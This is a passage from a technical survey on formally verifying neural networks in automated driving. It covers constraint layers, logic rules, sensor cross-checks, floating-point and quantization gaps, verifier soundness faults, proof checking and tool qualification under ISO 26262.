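The rule about box edges, the limit on the second difference and the size rule (if the network outputs the box, distance and class) all have the basic form of a property: f(x) is in Y for every x in X. X can be the set of all pixel arrays the network could receive, including coloured static. The grounding problem does not arise because nobody has to describe a pedestrian.

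A rule such as "if a pedestrian is within 20 metres, the network reports one" links the output to the scene, so a proof would need a formal description of every scene that contains a pedestrian and of the images it produces. A rule such as "every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point" also refers to the surroundings, but only through measured points, so a program can check it.

Engineers can use a constraint in four ways.

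| Use | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Proof after training | A verifier analyses the trained weights | The constraint holds for every input in the input set, if the proof succeeds |
| Enforcement by construction | A final layer can only produce permitted outputs | The constraint holds for every input |
| Training penalty | Violations on training examples increase the error that training tries to reduce | Nothing about new inputs |
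| Run-time check | A program tests each output in the car | The car notices every violation, but the network can still produce them |

Cheng and colleagues tried to verify motorway motion predictors after training and succeeded for some of them. This approach is unlikely to work for a camera network over all possible pixel values, because nothing in training makes the network keep its box edges in order on images of random noise.

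Construction avoids the problem. Instead of predicting both edges, the network predicts the left edge and a number w, and the final layer calculates

x_right = x_left + exp(w).

The exponential function is always positive, so the right edge is always to the right of the left edge. A reviewer can confirm this without a verifier.

Other rules allow alternatives. For example, a parked car must lie entirely to the left or entirely to the right of a lane. *MultiplexNet* (2021) gives the output layer one transformation for each alternative, and the output of each transformation satisfies the rule whatever the network computes. According to the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), MultiplexNet can handle any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The limit on the second difference fits this form if engineers apply it to each axis separately.

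### Paths that a vehicle can follow

Networks that predict the paths of other road users often violate these limits. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) counted a path as impossible if it contained a turn with a radius below 3 metres. This test was lenient, since an ordinary car needs a radius of 4.5 to 6 metres, but at least 16.5% of the paths from each unconstrained learned predictor failed it.

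One remedy is to replace an impossible path with one calculated from rules, but *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that these substitutes are often less accurate than the network's own predictions. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) builds the equations of motion into the network instead. The network's last layer receives an acceleration and a steering command for each time step, clips them to the permitted range, and calculates the resulting positions.

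Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to pedestrians and cyclists in *TPK*. For vehicles, the layer keeps acceleration between −8 and 8 metres per second squared by calculating 8·tanh(u) from the network's raw output u. It also limits the curvature of the path to 0.3 per metre, a minimum turning radius of 3.3 metres. The team tested the layer on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 city traffic scenes, against a transformer network called HPTR. The table shows the share of six-second paths that broke a limit in at least one step.

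| Paths | Acceleration | Curvature | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in traffic | 11% | 23.6% | 27% |
| Predicted by HPTR | 56% | 42% | 88% |
| Predicted with the kinematic layer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More than a quarter of the recorded paths are impossible, which must be due to measurement error. The largest recorded vehicle acceleration is 202 metres per second squared, about 20 times gravity. When positions are recorded every 0.1 seconds, a one-metre error in a single position is enough to produce it.

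A network that obeys physics cannot reproduce such data exactly, so it scores worse on it. Baden and colleagues found that the closest of six predictions was on average 0.90 metres from the recorded path with the kinematic layer, and 0.82 metres for HPTR trained with the same loss function. The real gap may be larger, since this version of HPTR seems to have trained for half as long. The original HPTR, which trained for longer and with a different loss function, reached 0.69 metres. Part of the gap comes from the data, because even when an algorithm chose the controls to follow each recorded path as closely as it could, the result was 0.21 metres off on average.

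The zeros in the table hold by construction, but only for the limits the researchers chose. At 15 metres per second, a turn with a radius of 3.3 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 15² × 0.3 = 67.5 metres per second squared, which no road tyre can provide. The two limits, applied separately, allow this turn, but the limit on the second difference excludes it because it covers acceleration in every direction. At that speed, it requires a radius of at least 26 metres.

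### ROAD-R, a driving dataset with 243 rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 logical rules for the labels in 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and described each box using a set of 41 labels for object type, action and location. Most of the rules state that two labels exclude each other. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) quotes another, that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other rules limit who can do what, such as "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together the rules permit about one in 440,000 of the possible label combinations.

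The researchers kept only rules that every labelled box satisfies. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people also cross elsewhere. They also had to leave out a correct rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some labels were wrong.

Six video networks trained on this data broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and usually about two. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, one requiring some kind of object and one requiring a location for anything other than a traffic light. Many of the violations are therefore probably due to missing labels, especially when a label needs a high score to count. But all six networks also predicted traffic lights that were both red and green.

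Giunchiglia and colleagues tried training penalties, corrections of the finished output, and both together. The table shows the results for their most accurate network. The score is average precision in percent, counting a box as found if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Version | Score | Obeys all rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | In at most 8% of predictions |
| Best training penalty | 31.78 | Hardly more often |
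| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | Always |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | Always |
| Best penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | Always |

The penalty produced almost all of the gain in accuracy, and the correction produced all of the compliance. The other two forms of the penalty made this network less accurate.

A penalty during training cannot ensure that the network conforms, although Salay and Czarnecki suggested that it could. For the rule that a light cannot be both red and green, the best penalty in the table is max(0, r + g − 1), where r and g are the scores for red and green, each between 0 and 1. If both scores are 0.45, the penalty is zero and does not push either score down. If the car counts every label with a score above 0.4, it then reports a light that is both red and green.

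The corrections come from a solver that finds the permitted set of labels with the lowest total penalty for changes. The solver took at most about a millisecond. Changing as few labels as possible made all six networks slightly less accurate, because this approach treats reliable and unreliable labels alike. Taking each label's reliability into account removed the drop in accuracy.

### Layers that enforce many rules at once

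Solving such a problem for each output can become slow as the number of rules grows. *Casper* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) does most of the computation before the network runs. Its layer makes decisions one at a time in a fixed order, each time picking the highest-scoring option that the earlier decisions still allow. A program derives extra rules in advance to keep an early decision from leaving a later one without a permitted option. The time needed to derive them can grow exponentially with the number of decisions that the rules tie together.

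The main test used maps from the video game Warcraft II. A network takes a map as input and predicts the lowest-weight path from one corner to the opposite one. A valid path has to be connected and reach that opposite corner.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 map | Cheapest, 12 × 12 map | Valid, 30 × 30 map | Cheapest, 30 × 30 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained with the layer, then layer removed | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
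| Trained and run with the layer | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

The second row confirms the result from ROAD-R, because a network trained under the rules no longer satisfied them once the layer was removed. Older methods that also guarantee valid paths all ran out of time on the larger map. Adding the layer to an existing network without retraining gave 78.3% on the smaller map, almost as good as training with it, so a supplier could add it to a network it has bought. On the larger map, though, nearly nine in ten of the guaranteed valid paths were not minimum-cost paths.

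### Rules that span several frames

Rules about change over time need a language in which engineers can refer to different moments. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for this purpose. In simplified form, the rule that an object keeps its class is

□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. (b = a ⇒ class(b) = class(a)).

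The sign □ means "in this frame and every later one", and @x stores the frame in which object a appeared, so that the formula can compare the object's class then and now. The logic can also require an object's boxes in neighbouring frames to overlap, which rules out sudden jumps. TQTL, an earlier logic for perception, could express the rule about classes but not the one about overlap.

The researchers tested their rules on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, using the output of the detector SqueezeDet. The detector classified one road user as a cyclist, changed to "pedestrian" after 0.08 seconds and changed back in the next frame, which violates the first rule. The left edge of object number 3 also jumped 355 pixels within 0.04 seconds because the number had passed from one pedestrian to another. Both boxes may have been in the right place. A violation therefore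 proves that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes further work. The tool also found inconsistencies in KITTI's human-checked labels.

These are checks of recorded data, not proofs about the network. To prove that a detector never changes an object's class, a verifier would need the set of all pairs of consecutive images that a camera could record. Defining that set again requires a description of the scene and how it moves, while checking a recording requires only the recording. Checking some formulas can take exponential time, so the researchers identified a restricted set that a program can check quickly.

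Every such formula also depends on the perception software to supply the objects and classes it refers to. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, regard the additional learned modules that such logics need as slow and brittle. Their own logic instead refers directly to a learned numerical representation of the sensor data. Its results agreed well with what actually happened in robot manipulation tasks, but such a monitor is only as reliable as the learned representation, and they did not test it on cars.

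### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor provides evidence that doesn't come from the network being checked. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on driving data. In one scene, the comparison revealed a car that the camera detector had missed and a truck whose size the lidar detector had overestimated. The paper also checked for multiple boxes on one vehicle and found a truck that had been reported as three.

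Such checks can be fast enough to run in a moving car. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) found that comparing the reported objects with lidar data over an area of 100 by 100 metres took 12 milliseconds on average. Checking the plausibility of about 30 objects took another 5 milliseconds.

Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier check a radar network's predictions against the physics of radar. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026), they take the position, size and heading that the network predicts for a vehicle and calculate the radar reflections such a vehicle should cause, including those from its spinning wheels. They then compare these with the recorded reflections and adjust the predicted heading to reduce the difference. On 1,192 recorded frames, this made the headings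 about 19% more accurate. However, the physical model contains parameters fitted to measurements, and the method gives no bound on the remaining error.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, come closest to a proof. Their safety check uses a conventional program that groups lidar points into obstacles by geometric rules, without classifying them. They analysed this program mathematically to find out which obstacles it is certain to detect. A simple version of such a guarantee is that the program detects every obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

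y ≥ a·x + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose that a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. An obstacle 0.3 metres tall is then certain to be detected within 20 metres. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 10 metres per second. For a child one metre tall, the distance is 90 metres and the speed 25 metres per second.

If the lidar program finds an obstacle on a collision course that the neural network has missed, the car brakes. The guarantee applies to the lidar program and the braking function, so the neural network can be any size and opaque. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, including that data arrives on time and without loss. Engineers can specify the requirement because it is Salay and Czarnecki's "detect obstacles" instead of "detect pedestrians".

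### Why a consistent output can miss the pedestrian

Most of these rules constrain only the objects that a network reports, so an empty list satisfies them. The ROAD-R rules require every box to have a label but don't require any box to exist. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume in several formulas that the detector always detects objects. A formula that requires each detected object to reappear in the following frames is violated when the detector loses a pedestrian, but not when it never detects the pedestrian.

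Plausibility checks therefore remove false objects much more easily than they reveal missing ones. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022), for example, uses lidar and camera data to test whether each reported car is real, and greatly reduces the number of false ones. Missed obstacles account for more of the fatal crashes that investigators have explained, though braking for a false object can also cause a rear-end collision. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes with public reports in which the automated system was controlling the car. In three, the system did not detect the obstacle in its path. In the fourth, the sensors detected a pedestrian, but the system kept changing its classification and eventually ignored the person.

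In the fourth crash, a monitor checking that object classes stay stable would have detected a violation early enough to give a warning. In the other three, only another source of information could have helped, such as a lidar check independent of the detector.

Predicted paths have the same weakness. A prediction that the car ahead will continue at constant speed implies zero acceleration, so it satisfies every acceleration limit even while that car is braking hard.

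### How a correction can hide an error

A violation is often the only sign that a network's output is unreliable, and enforcing the rule removes that sign. Suppose a network gives a traffic light a score of 0.7 for red and 0.8 for green. The light can't be both, so the car could slow down and check again. A correction that keeps only the higher score would report green, and the car would get no warning if the light were actually red.

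The layer of Konathala and colleagues makes its decisions in a fixed order, and the result can depend on that order. Suppose a network scores a figure beside the road 0.55 for "sign", 0.45 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "crossing", and the rule is that signs do not cross. If the layer decides the type first, the output is a sign that is not crossing. If it decides the action first, the output is a pedestrian who is crossing. Both outputs obey the rule, so the guarantee covers both.

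A program could correct the detection of the pedestrian who seems to be four metres tall by deleting it, shrinking the box or reducing the distance to 12.2 metres. If the distance was wrong, deleting the detection removes a real person who is closer than the network reported. Reducing the distance is the safest choice, since the worst outcome is unnecessary braking. Engineers can build this correction into the final layer as d′ = min(d, 2,440/h), where d is the reported distance in metres and h is the height of the box in pixels.

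Rules about consistency over time carry a similar risk. If software keeps an object's class stable by always using the first one, a cyclist whom the detector mistakes for a sign in the first frame stays labeled as a sign, however clear the later frames are.

A simple remedy is for the car to store the network's raw output along with the corrected one and treat every correction as a detected fault. A monitor counts these faults and can make the car slow down. A kinematic layer never produces a violation to count, so engineers can instead record how often the network's raw commands push the acceleration close to its limit, because a network that keeps predicting emergency braking in calm traffic is probably wrong.

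## Whether a proof about the network holds for the software in the car

A verifier reads a trained network from a file and proves a property of the mathematical function that the file describes. Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires evidence about a software unit, which is code that runs in the car. That code calculates with limited-precision numbers on a particular chip and exchanges data with other software. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the function and the code the implementation gap. The usual file format, ONNX, does not fix the order in which a program adds up a neuron's inputs, so two programs can both follow the file and return different outputs.

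### Rounding

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, and a verifier that reasons in exact arithmetic would prove this. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which the 32-bit version breaks the rule:

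- x = 15 gives 0.9375
- x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994

For the second input, the computer rounds 1 + |x| up from 16.00000286 to 16.0000038, so the result of the division is slightly too small. A drop this small would not matter to a braking function, and engineers can allow for it by adding a tolerance to the property.

Rounding can break a proved property only if the proof's margin is smaller than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard searched for such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They took 64 images for which the exact solver MIPVerify had proved robustness, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the solver to find the image in the ball that came closest to changing the answer, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running program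 misclassified it.

Jia and Rinard tried this in 320 cases, 64 for each of five ways of computing the convolution layers, and succeeded in 82. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately.

These images were chosen to have almost no margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether ordinary images are also affected. The test used a certifier (a program that proves robustness from a Lipschitz bound) whose code had a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no certified test image whose certificate failed at the usual radius. Failures occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less.

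Murray then altered the weights of a classifier for handwritten digits to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the large numbers and loses the low-order digits that determine the answer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, the search found an image within the radius that the running program classified differently. A CIFAR-10 network altered in a similar way had 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

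Rounding is therefore a small risk for a network that a carmaker trains normally and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. A network bought from a supplier needs more care, because someone could have chosen its weights to cause rounding failures.

### Conversion to 8-bit integers

Many chips run networks with 8-bit integers, which save memory and power but round much more coarsely. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes how each real number γ is converted to an integer q, with γ ≈ s·(q − z). The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for zero.

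Suppose the last layer of a braking network computes the demand 0.244·v − 0.016·d from the speed v and the distance d. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres, the demand is 4.88 − 0.80 = 4.08 metres per second squared. The minimum is v²/(2d) = 4, so a verifier can prove that the network meets it at this point. Quantizing the weights with a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0 turns them into the integers 24 and −2, which stand for 0.24 and −0.02. The demand in the car is then 4.8 − 1.0 = 3.8, which is below the minimum.

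A wider margin would have prevented this. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005, so at this input it can change the demand by at most 0.005 × 20 + 0.005 × 50 = 0.35. If the verifier had to prove a demand of at least 4.35, the proof would also cover the rounded weights. The network above would fail this test, and its developers would have to retrain it or use a finer scale. *QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the difference between the outputs of a whole network and its 4-bit or 8-bit version over a set of inputs.

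Engineers can also verify the integer version directly. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that no value overflows, so platforms that add in different orders still agree. The proof is harder, though, because verifiers built for real numbers need a different encoding for integers, and every rounding step makes the output jump. The binarized traffic-sign networks are an extreme case, and no tool could prove anything about them.

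Jia and Rinard suggest a compromise for networks that run in floating point. If every weight and every input to a layer is a multiple of 0.01, the exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.0001. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple then recovers the exact value, as long as the program's error stays below 0.00005.

### Before and after the network

Software usually resizes and rescales a camera image before the network receives it. Suppose it halves the resolution at an edge where the pixel values change from 40 to 200. Averaging the two pixels gives 120, but keeping only the first gives 40. If engineers verify the network on images resized one way and the car resizes them the other way, that pixel differs by 80 steps, ten times the largest radius used for CIFAR-10. Averaging and rescaling are linear, so engineers can add them to the network as extra layers and verify the combined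 network.

The step after a detector is harder to include in a proof. Most detectors report several overlapping boxes for one object, and another program keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any box whose IoU with it is above a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose two people walk side by side, each in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with one box 13 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 2,700 square pixels and together cover 5,300, so the IoU is 0.51 and the program deletes one person's box. At 14 pixels the IoU is 0.48 and both boxes remain. A proof that the network reports both people would hold in either case, but at 13 pixels the braking function receives only one of them.

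The merging program is conventional code, so engineers can specify and verify it as usual. They then have to connect that proof to the one about the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya et al., 2026) does this for a simple model of a car that steers against a crosswind. The network receives the current sensor reading p and the previous reading q. If both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, its output has to be within 1.25 of q − 2p.

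A verifier proves that the network has a given property. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, then shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road indefinitely if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor error is at most 0.25. Both programs receive the property from a single text written in the Vehicle language, so both proofs use the same definition. However, Vehicle treats the network's values as real numbers, so rounding in the car's software still needs a separate argument.

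### Compilers and accelerators

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. The software that runs a network orders the operations to suit the chip, and may also fuse layers or switch between convolution methods depending on the load.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that detect the order or precision of a calculation, and used them to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. On one graphics processor, a manipulated network classified 98.11% of images correctly when the program processed them ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one. The researchers ran ten verifier set-ups on networks of this kind. All ten detected the backdoor that was easiest to find but missed the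 one triggered by a change of precision.

Such neurons would have to be built deliberately, but the results show that a proof has to specify the conditions under which the network will run, including the number of images per batch. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation can give a valid proof for the running program if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is easier to arrange in a car, where the manufacturer chooses the chip and the software, than on a shared server.

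### Margins that cover rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 is not a safe rule of thumb, because the network's weights determine how large the rounding error can become. Murray's method calculates the error for each network. An ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires the margin between the two highest scores to exceed the most that it can shrink within the radius. Murray's method also subtracts a bound on the rounding error for every image within the radius. It rejected all the false certificates that the searches had found.

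The table shows the share of test images certified for 32-bit execution. For the last column, the certifier also ran each image in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding error more closely. Engineers can do this before release.

| Images | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
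| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The stricter check loses no certifications in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory also does not cover fused operations or special accelerator routines. ERAN, an older tool that accounts for rounding, lost most of its 32-bit proofs on three of five image networks, even in a configuration that underestimated rounding error.

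### Proving the generated code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues collected 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, each with a property to check. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. The researchers ran the 2024 versions of eight general-purpose C verification tools for up to 900 seconds per program.

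| Tool | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no answer in the rest. Most errors were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but do not lead to a faulty network being accepted. Only PeSCo reported false properties as proved. The best tool proved 76 of the 450 true properties, most of them about single functions or layers. For 296 properties of small control networks, only CBMC gave any answers, and it gave 80.

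Earlier versions of some of these tools were much worse. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers, because of a fault in one of its algorithms that nobody noticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved more programs but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version again gave none but solved only 114 programs.

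The benchmark also contains some reassuring evidence about ordinary verifiers. When 208 false properties from the neural network competition were translated into C, the known counterexamples still worked for 206 of them. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer for small control networks, though it is little evidence about true properties.

### Faults in the verifier

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for finding errors in the code of verifiers. It contains 26 small networks trained to have a total of 206 counterexamples that the usual searches cannot find. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

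α,β-CROWN reported ten false proofs when it split on neurons, and so did NeuralSAT. Both tools used the same library to compute bounds for layers that average neighbouring values. The library assumed that the averaging window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it did not. The developers have corrected the library, and both tools have adopted the correction.

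The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, reported 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version reported no false proofs, though it no longer supports transformers. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had reported proofs for every instance of a transformer benchmark, but the proofs turned out to be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a benchmark that can expose such errors because every instance has a counterexample.

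### Proofs that a second program checks

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but to check a proof, another program needs a record of the verifier's reasoning. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this record as a tree. Each branch is a case the verifier considered, such as a neuron being active, and each end point holds numbers that show that the case is impossible.

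The property was that the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs at most 1.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. In the case x₁ > x₂, a violation would need x₁ − x₂ > 1.5. The record lists the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, each with a multiplier of 1. The checker multiplies and adds them to get x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts the violation. Because the checker only multiplies, adds and compares, it can be a much simpler program than the verifier.

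*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so a fault or rounding error in the solver cannot make a false proof pass the check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proved correct.

Exact arithmetic makes proof checking slower, and the proof records can be huge. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a checked proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't account for rounding in the car.

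### Confidence in tools under ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers software tools, including verifiers. Developers assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If so, they rate how likely they are to notice the fault. The answers determine the tool's confidence level, from 1 to 3. Level 1 requires nothing more, but at levels 2 and 3 developers have to qualify the tool by providing evidence that it is suitable for its purpose.

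A verifier whose proofs replace tests can leave an error undetected, so it belongs at level 3 if nothing else would reveal a false proof. For ASIL C and D, the standard then highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard, while experience from earlier use is only recommended. The averaging fault supports ranking earlier use lower, since the fault was still present in the version of α,β-CROWN prepared for the 2024 competition. Research tools are seldom developed under a safety standard, so validation is the realistic option. It should cover the layer types and settings of the network in question.

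A separate checker could make this much easier. If it confirms every proof, developers can argue that they would notice a fault in the verifier, which would put the verifier at level 1. They would then have to justify confidence in the checker instead, but it is smaller and changes less often.

The compiler that turns the network into code for the car's chip is also a tool under Part 8. Its faults can alter the network after the proof, and a proof checker would not detect the change. Part 6 highly recommends back-to-back tests at ASIL C and D where applicable. In these tests, developers run the model and the code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the largest difference in a million runs is 0.02 metres per second squared, a proved margin of 0.35 is more than enough to cover it, although the tests do not rule out a larger difference on another input.

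## Whether partial proofs meet the purpose of formal verification at ASIL C and D

Even if a second program has confirmed a supplier's proof about a network, and the proof's margin covers rounding, an assessor at ASIL C or D still has to decide how much the proof counts as evidence. Part 6 only recommends formal verification, as one of several alternatives, so naming it as the method does little to answer that question. The proof counts if it helps meet the objectives of unit verification.

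### What unit verification has to show

Clause 9 of the 2018 edition sets six aims, and NVIDIA's process for the SPARK language addresses each of them. A unit must fulfil its requirements, and its code must match its design and the specification of the hardware interface. Developers need confidence that the unit contains no unintended functionality. The unit must also have enough memory and computing time, and include any safety measures resulting from the safety analyses. Computing time is often easier to check for a network than for other code, because a network of fixed size usually does the same calculations for every image.

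The 2011 edition, which Salay and Czarnecki adapt, also required unit tests to demonstrate robustness. The 2018 edition lists robustness among the design properties in Clause 8. NVIDIA addresses it there by checking that no value leaves its permitted range, no number overflows and nothing divides by zero. In research on neural networks, robustness usually means that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The two meanings overlap when a sensor delivers a value that the developers did not expect.

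### Why NVIDIA can leave proved code untested

NVIDIA does not test the requirements that GNATprove has proved, even at their boundary values. At ASIL D, NVIDIA also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the conditions in the code. It accepts untested statements in routines whose requirements are all formally specified.

A routine can satisfy one contract and still be wrong. In a car without automated braking, the routine that switches the brake lamps might have a single contract, that the lamps are on if the driver presses the pedal. A routine that never switches the lamps off satisfies it. A reviewer can spot the missing case and add that the lamps are off if nobody presses the pedal. GNATprove also checks which variables the routine reads and writes, so the routine cannot release the parking brake as a side effect. With both contracts and the list of variables proved, the routine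 can do only what the engineers intended.

The same checks show very little about a pedestrian detector. It takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, as declared, so the check on variables always succeeds. Any mistake lies in how the boxes depend on the image. A proof that the output is stable under small changes to each of 10,000 images leaves most of that relationship unverified, and no reviewer can list the cases it leaves out.

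Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either, because a network's code has so few branches that a single image executes nearly all of it. Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. But a test can activate a neuron even when the network's answer is wrong.

A network with measured inputs can come much closer to NVIDIA's condition. Suppose a verifier proves that a braking demand always lies between the minimum needed to stop in time, v²/(2s), and 0.5 metres per second squared above it, for every speed v and distance s at which the function should act. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres, the demand must then lie between 4 and 4.5. A reviewer can judge whether a variation of 0.5 is harmless. If it is, and the proof also covers the arithmetic used in the car, more tests of this requirement would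 add little.

### Proofs that need no functional specification

NVIDIA's process also accepts a kind of proof that does not depend on complete requirements. Even when nobody has specified what a routine is for, GNATprove can prove that its SPARK code has no run-time errors, such as writing outside an array, overflowing a number or dividing by zero.

NVIDIA uses these proofs to support robustness and counts them as static code analysis, which Part 6 highly recommends at every ASIL. Developers must also simplify or justify any routine with more than ten independent paths unless it has been proved. So at least one company takes Part 6 to accept proofs of partial properties as valid evidence.

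Some properties of neural networks apply to every input, and violating them is always a fault. One is the absence of integer overflow. In an 8-bit network with weights between −128 and 127 and inputs between 0 and 255, each product is at most 32,640 in size, and a 32-bit sum can hold 65,793 of them. A neuron with 4,096 inputs therefore cannot overflow, whatever the camera image. Another is that the left edge of a bounding box must lie to the left of its right edge.

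Local robustness is less similar to freedom from run-time errors. Dividing by zero is always an error, but a network may be right to change its answer, for example if the change in the image makes a pedestrian in dark clothes visible. GNATprove's proofs also cover every input that a routine's contract allows, while robustness proofs cover small regions around chosen images.

In NVIDIA's process, developers who prove that code has no run-time errors must still test that it does what it is meant to do. By the same reasoning, a network with some proved properties still needs tests for everything the proofs don't cover, which for a camera network is nearly all of its behavior.

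### The five families and the purposes of Part 6

The table gives a separate assessment for each family of properties, assuming that the proof succeeds and holds for the software in the car. The last row shows proofs about conventional code for comparison.

| Property | Requirements fulfilled | No unintended functionality | Robust to faulty or disturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | No, because a wrong answer can be stable | Slightly: no change of answer near the chosen images | Partly: small disturbances of those images |
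| Output bounds | Yes, if the requirement is itself a limit | Partly: no forbidden output in the input set | Yes, if the input set includes faulty readings |
| Monotonicity | Partly, and only with an output bound | Partly: no reversals over the input range | Partly: it needs a limit on how fast the output changes |
| Invariance to physical changes | No, because the answer on the clear image may be wrong | Slightly: no reaction to the modelled change | Partly: as far as the model of fog or light is accurate |
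| Geometry and physics | Partly: missed objects usually break no rule | Partly: no impossible outputs | Partly: errors can still look plausible |
| No run-time errors | No | Slightly: no corrupted memory | Yes, in the sense of Part 6 |

Output bounds are the only kind of partial proof that can show by itself that a network meets a requirement. This works for a braking estimator, whose minimum demand is a formula, but rarely for a camera network, whose requirement is to recognise something.

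Combining the families of properties helps much more when the inputs are measured quantities than when they are images. A lower bound, an upper bound and monotonicity together leave little room for error in a braking estimator's output. A pedestrian detector could have every property in the table and still miss pedestrians in images that no proof covers.

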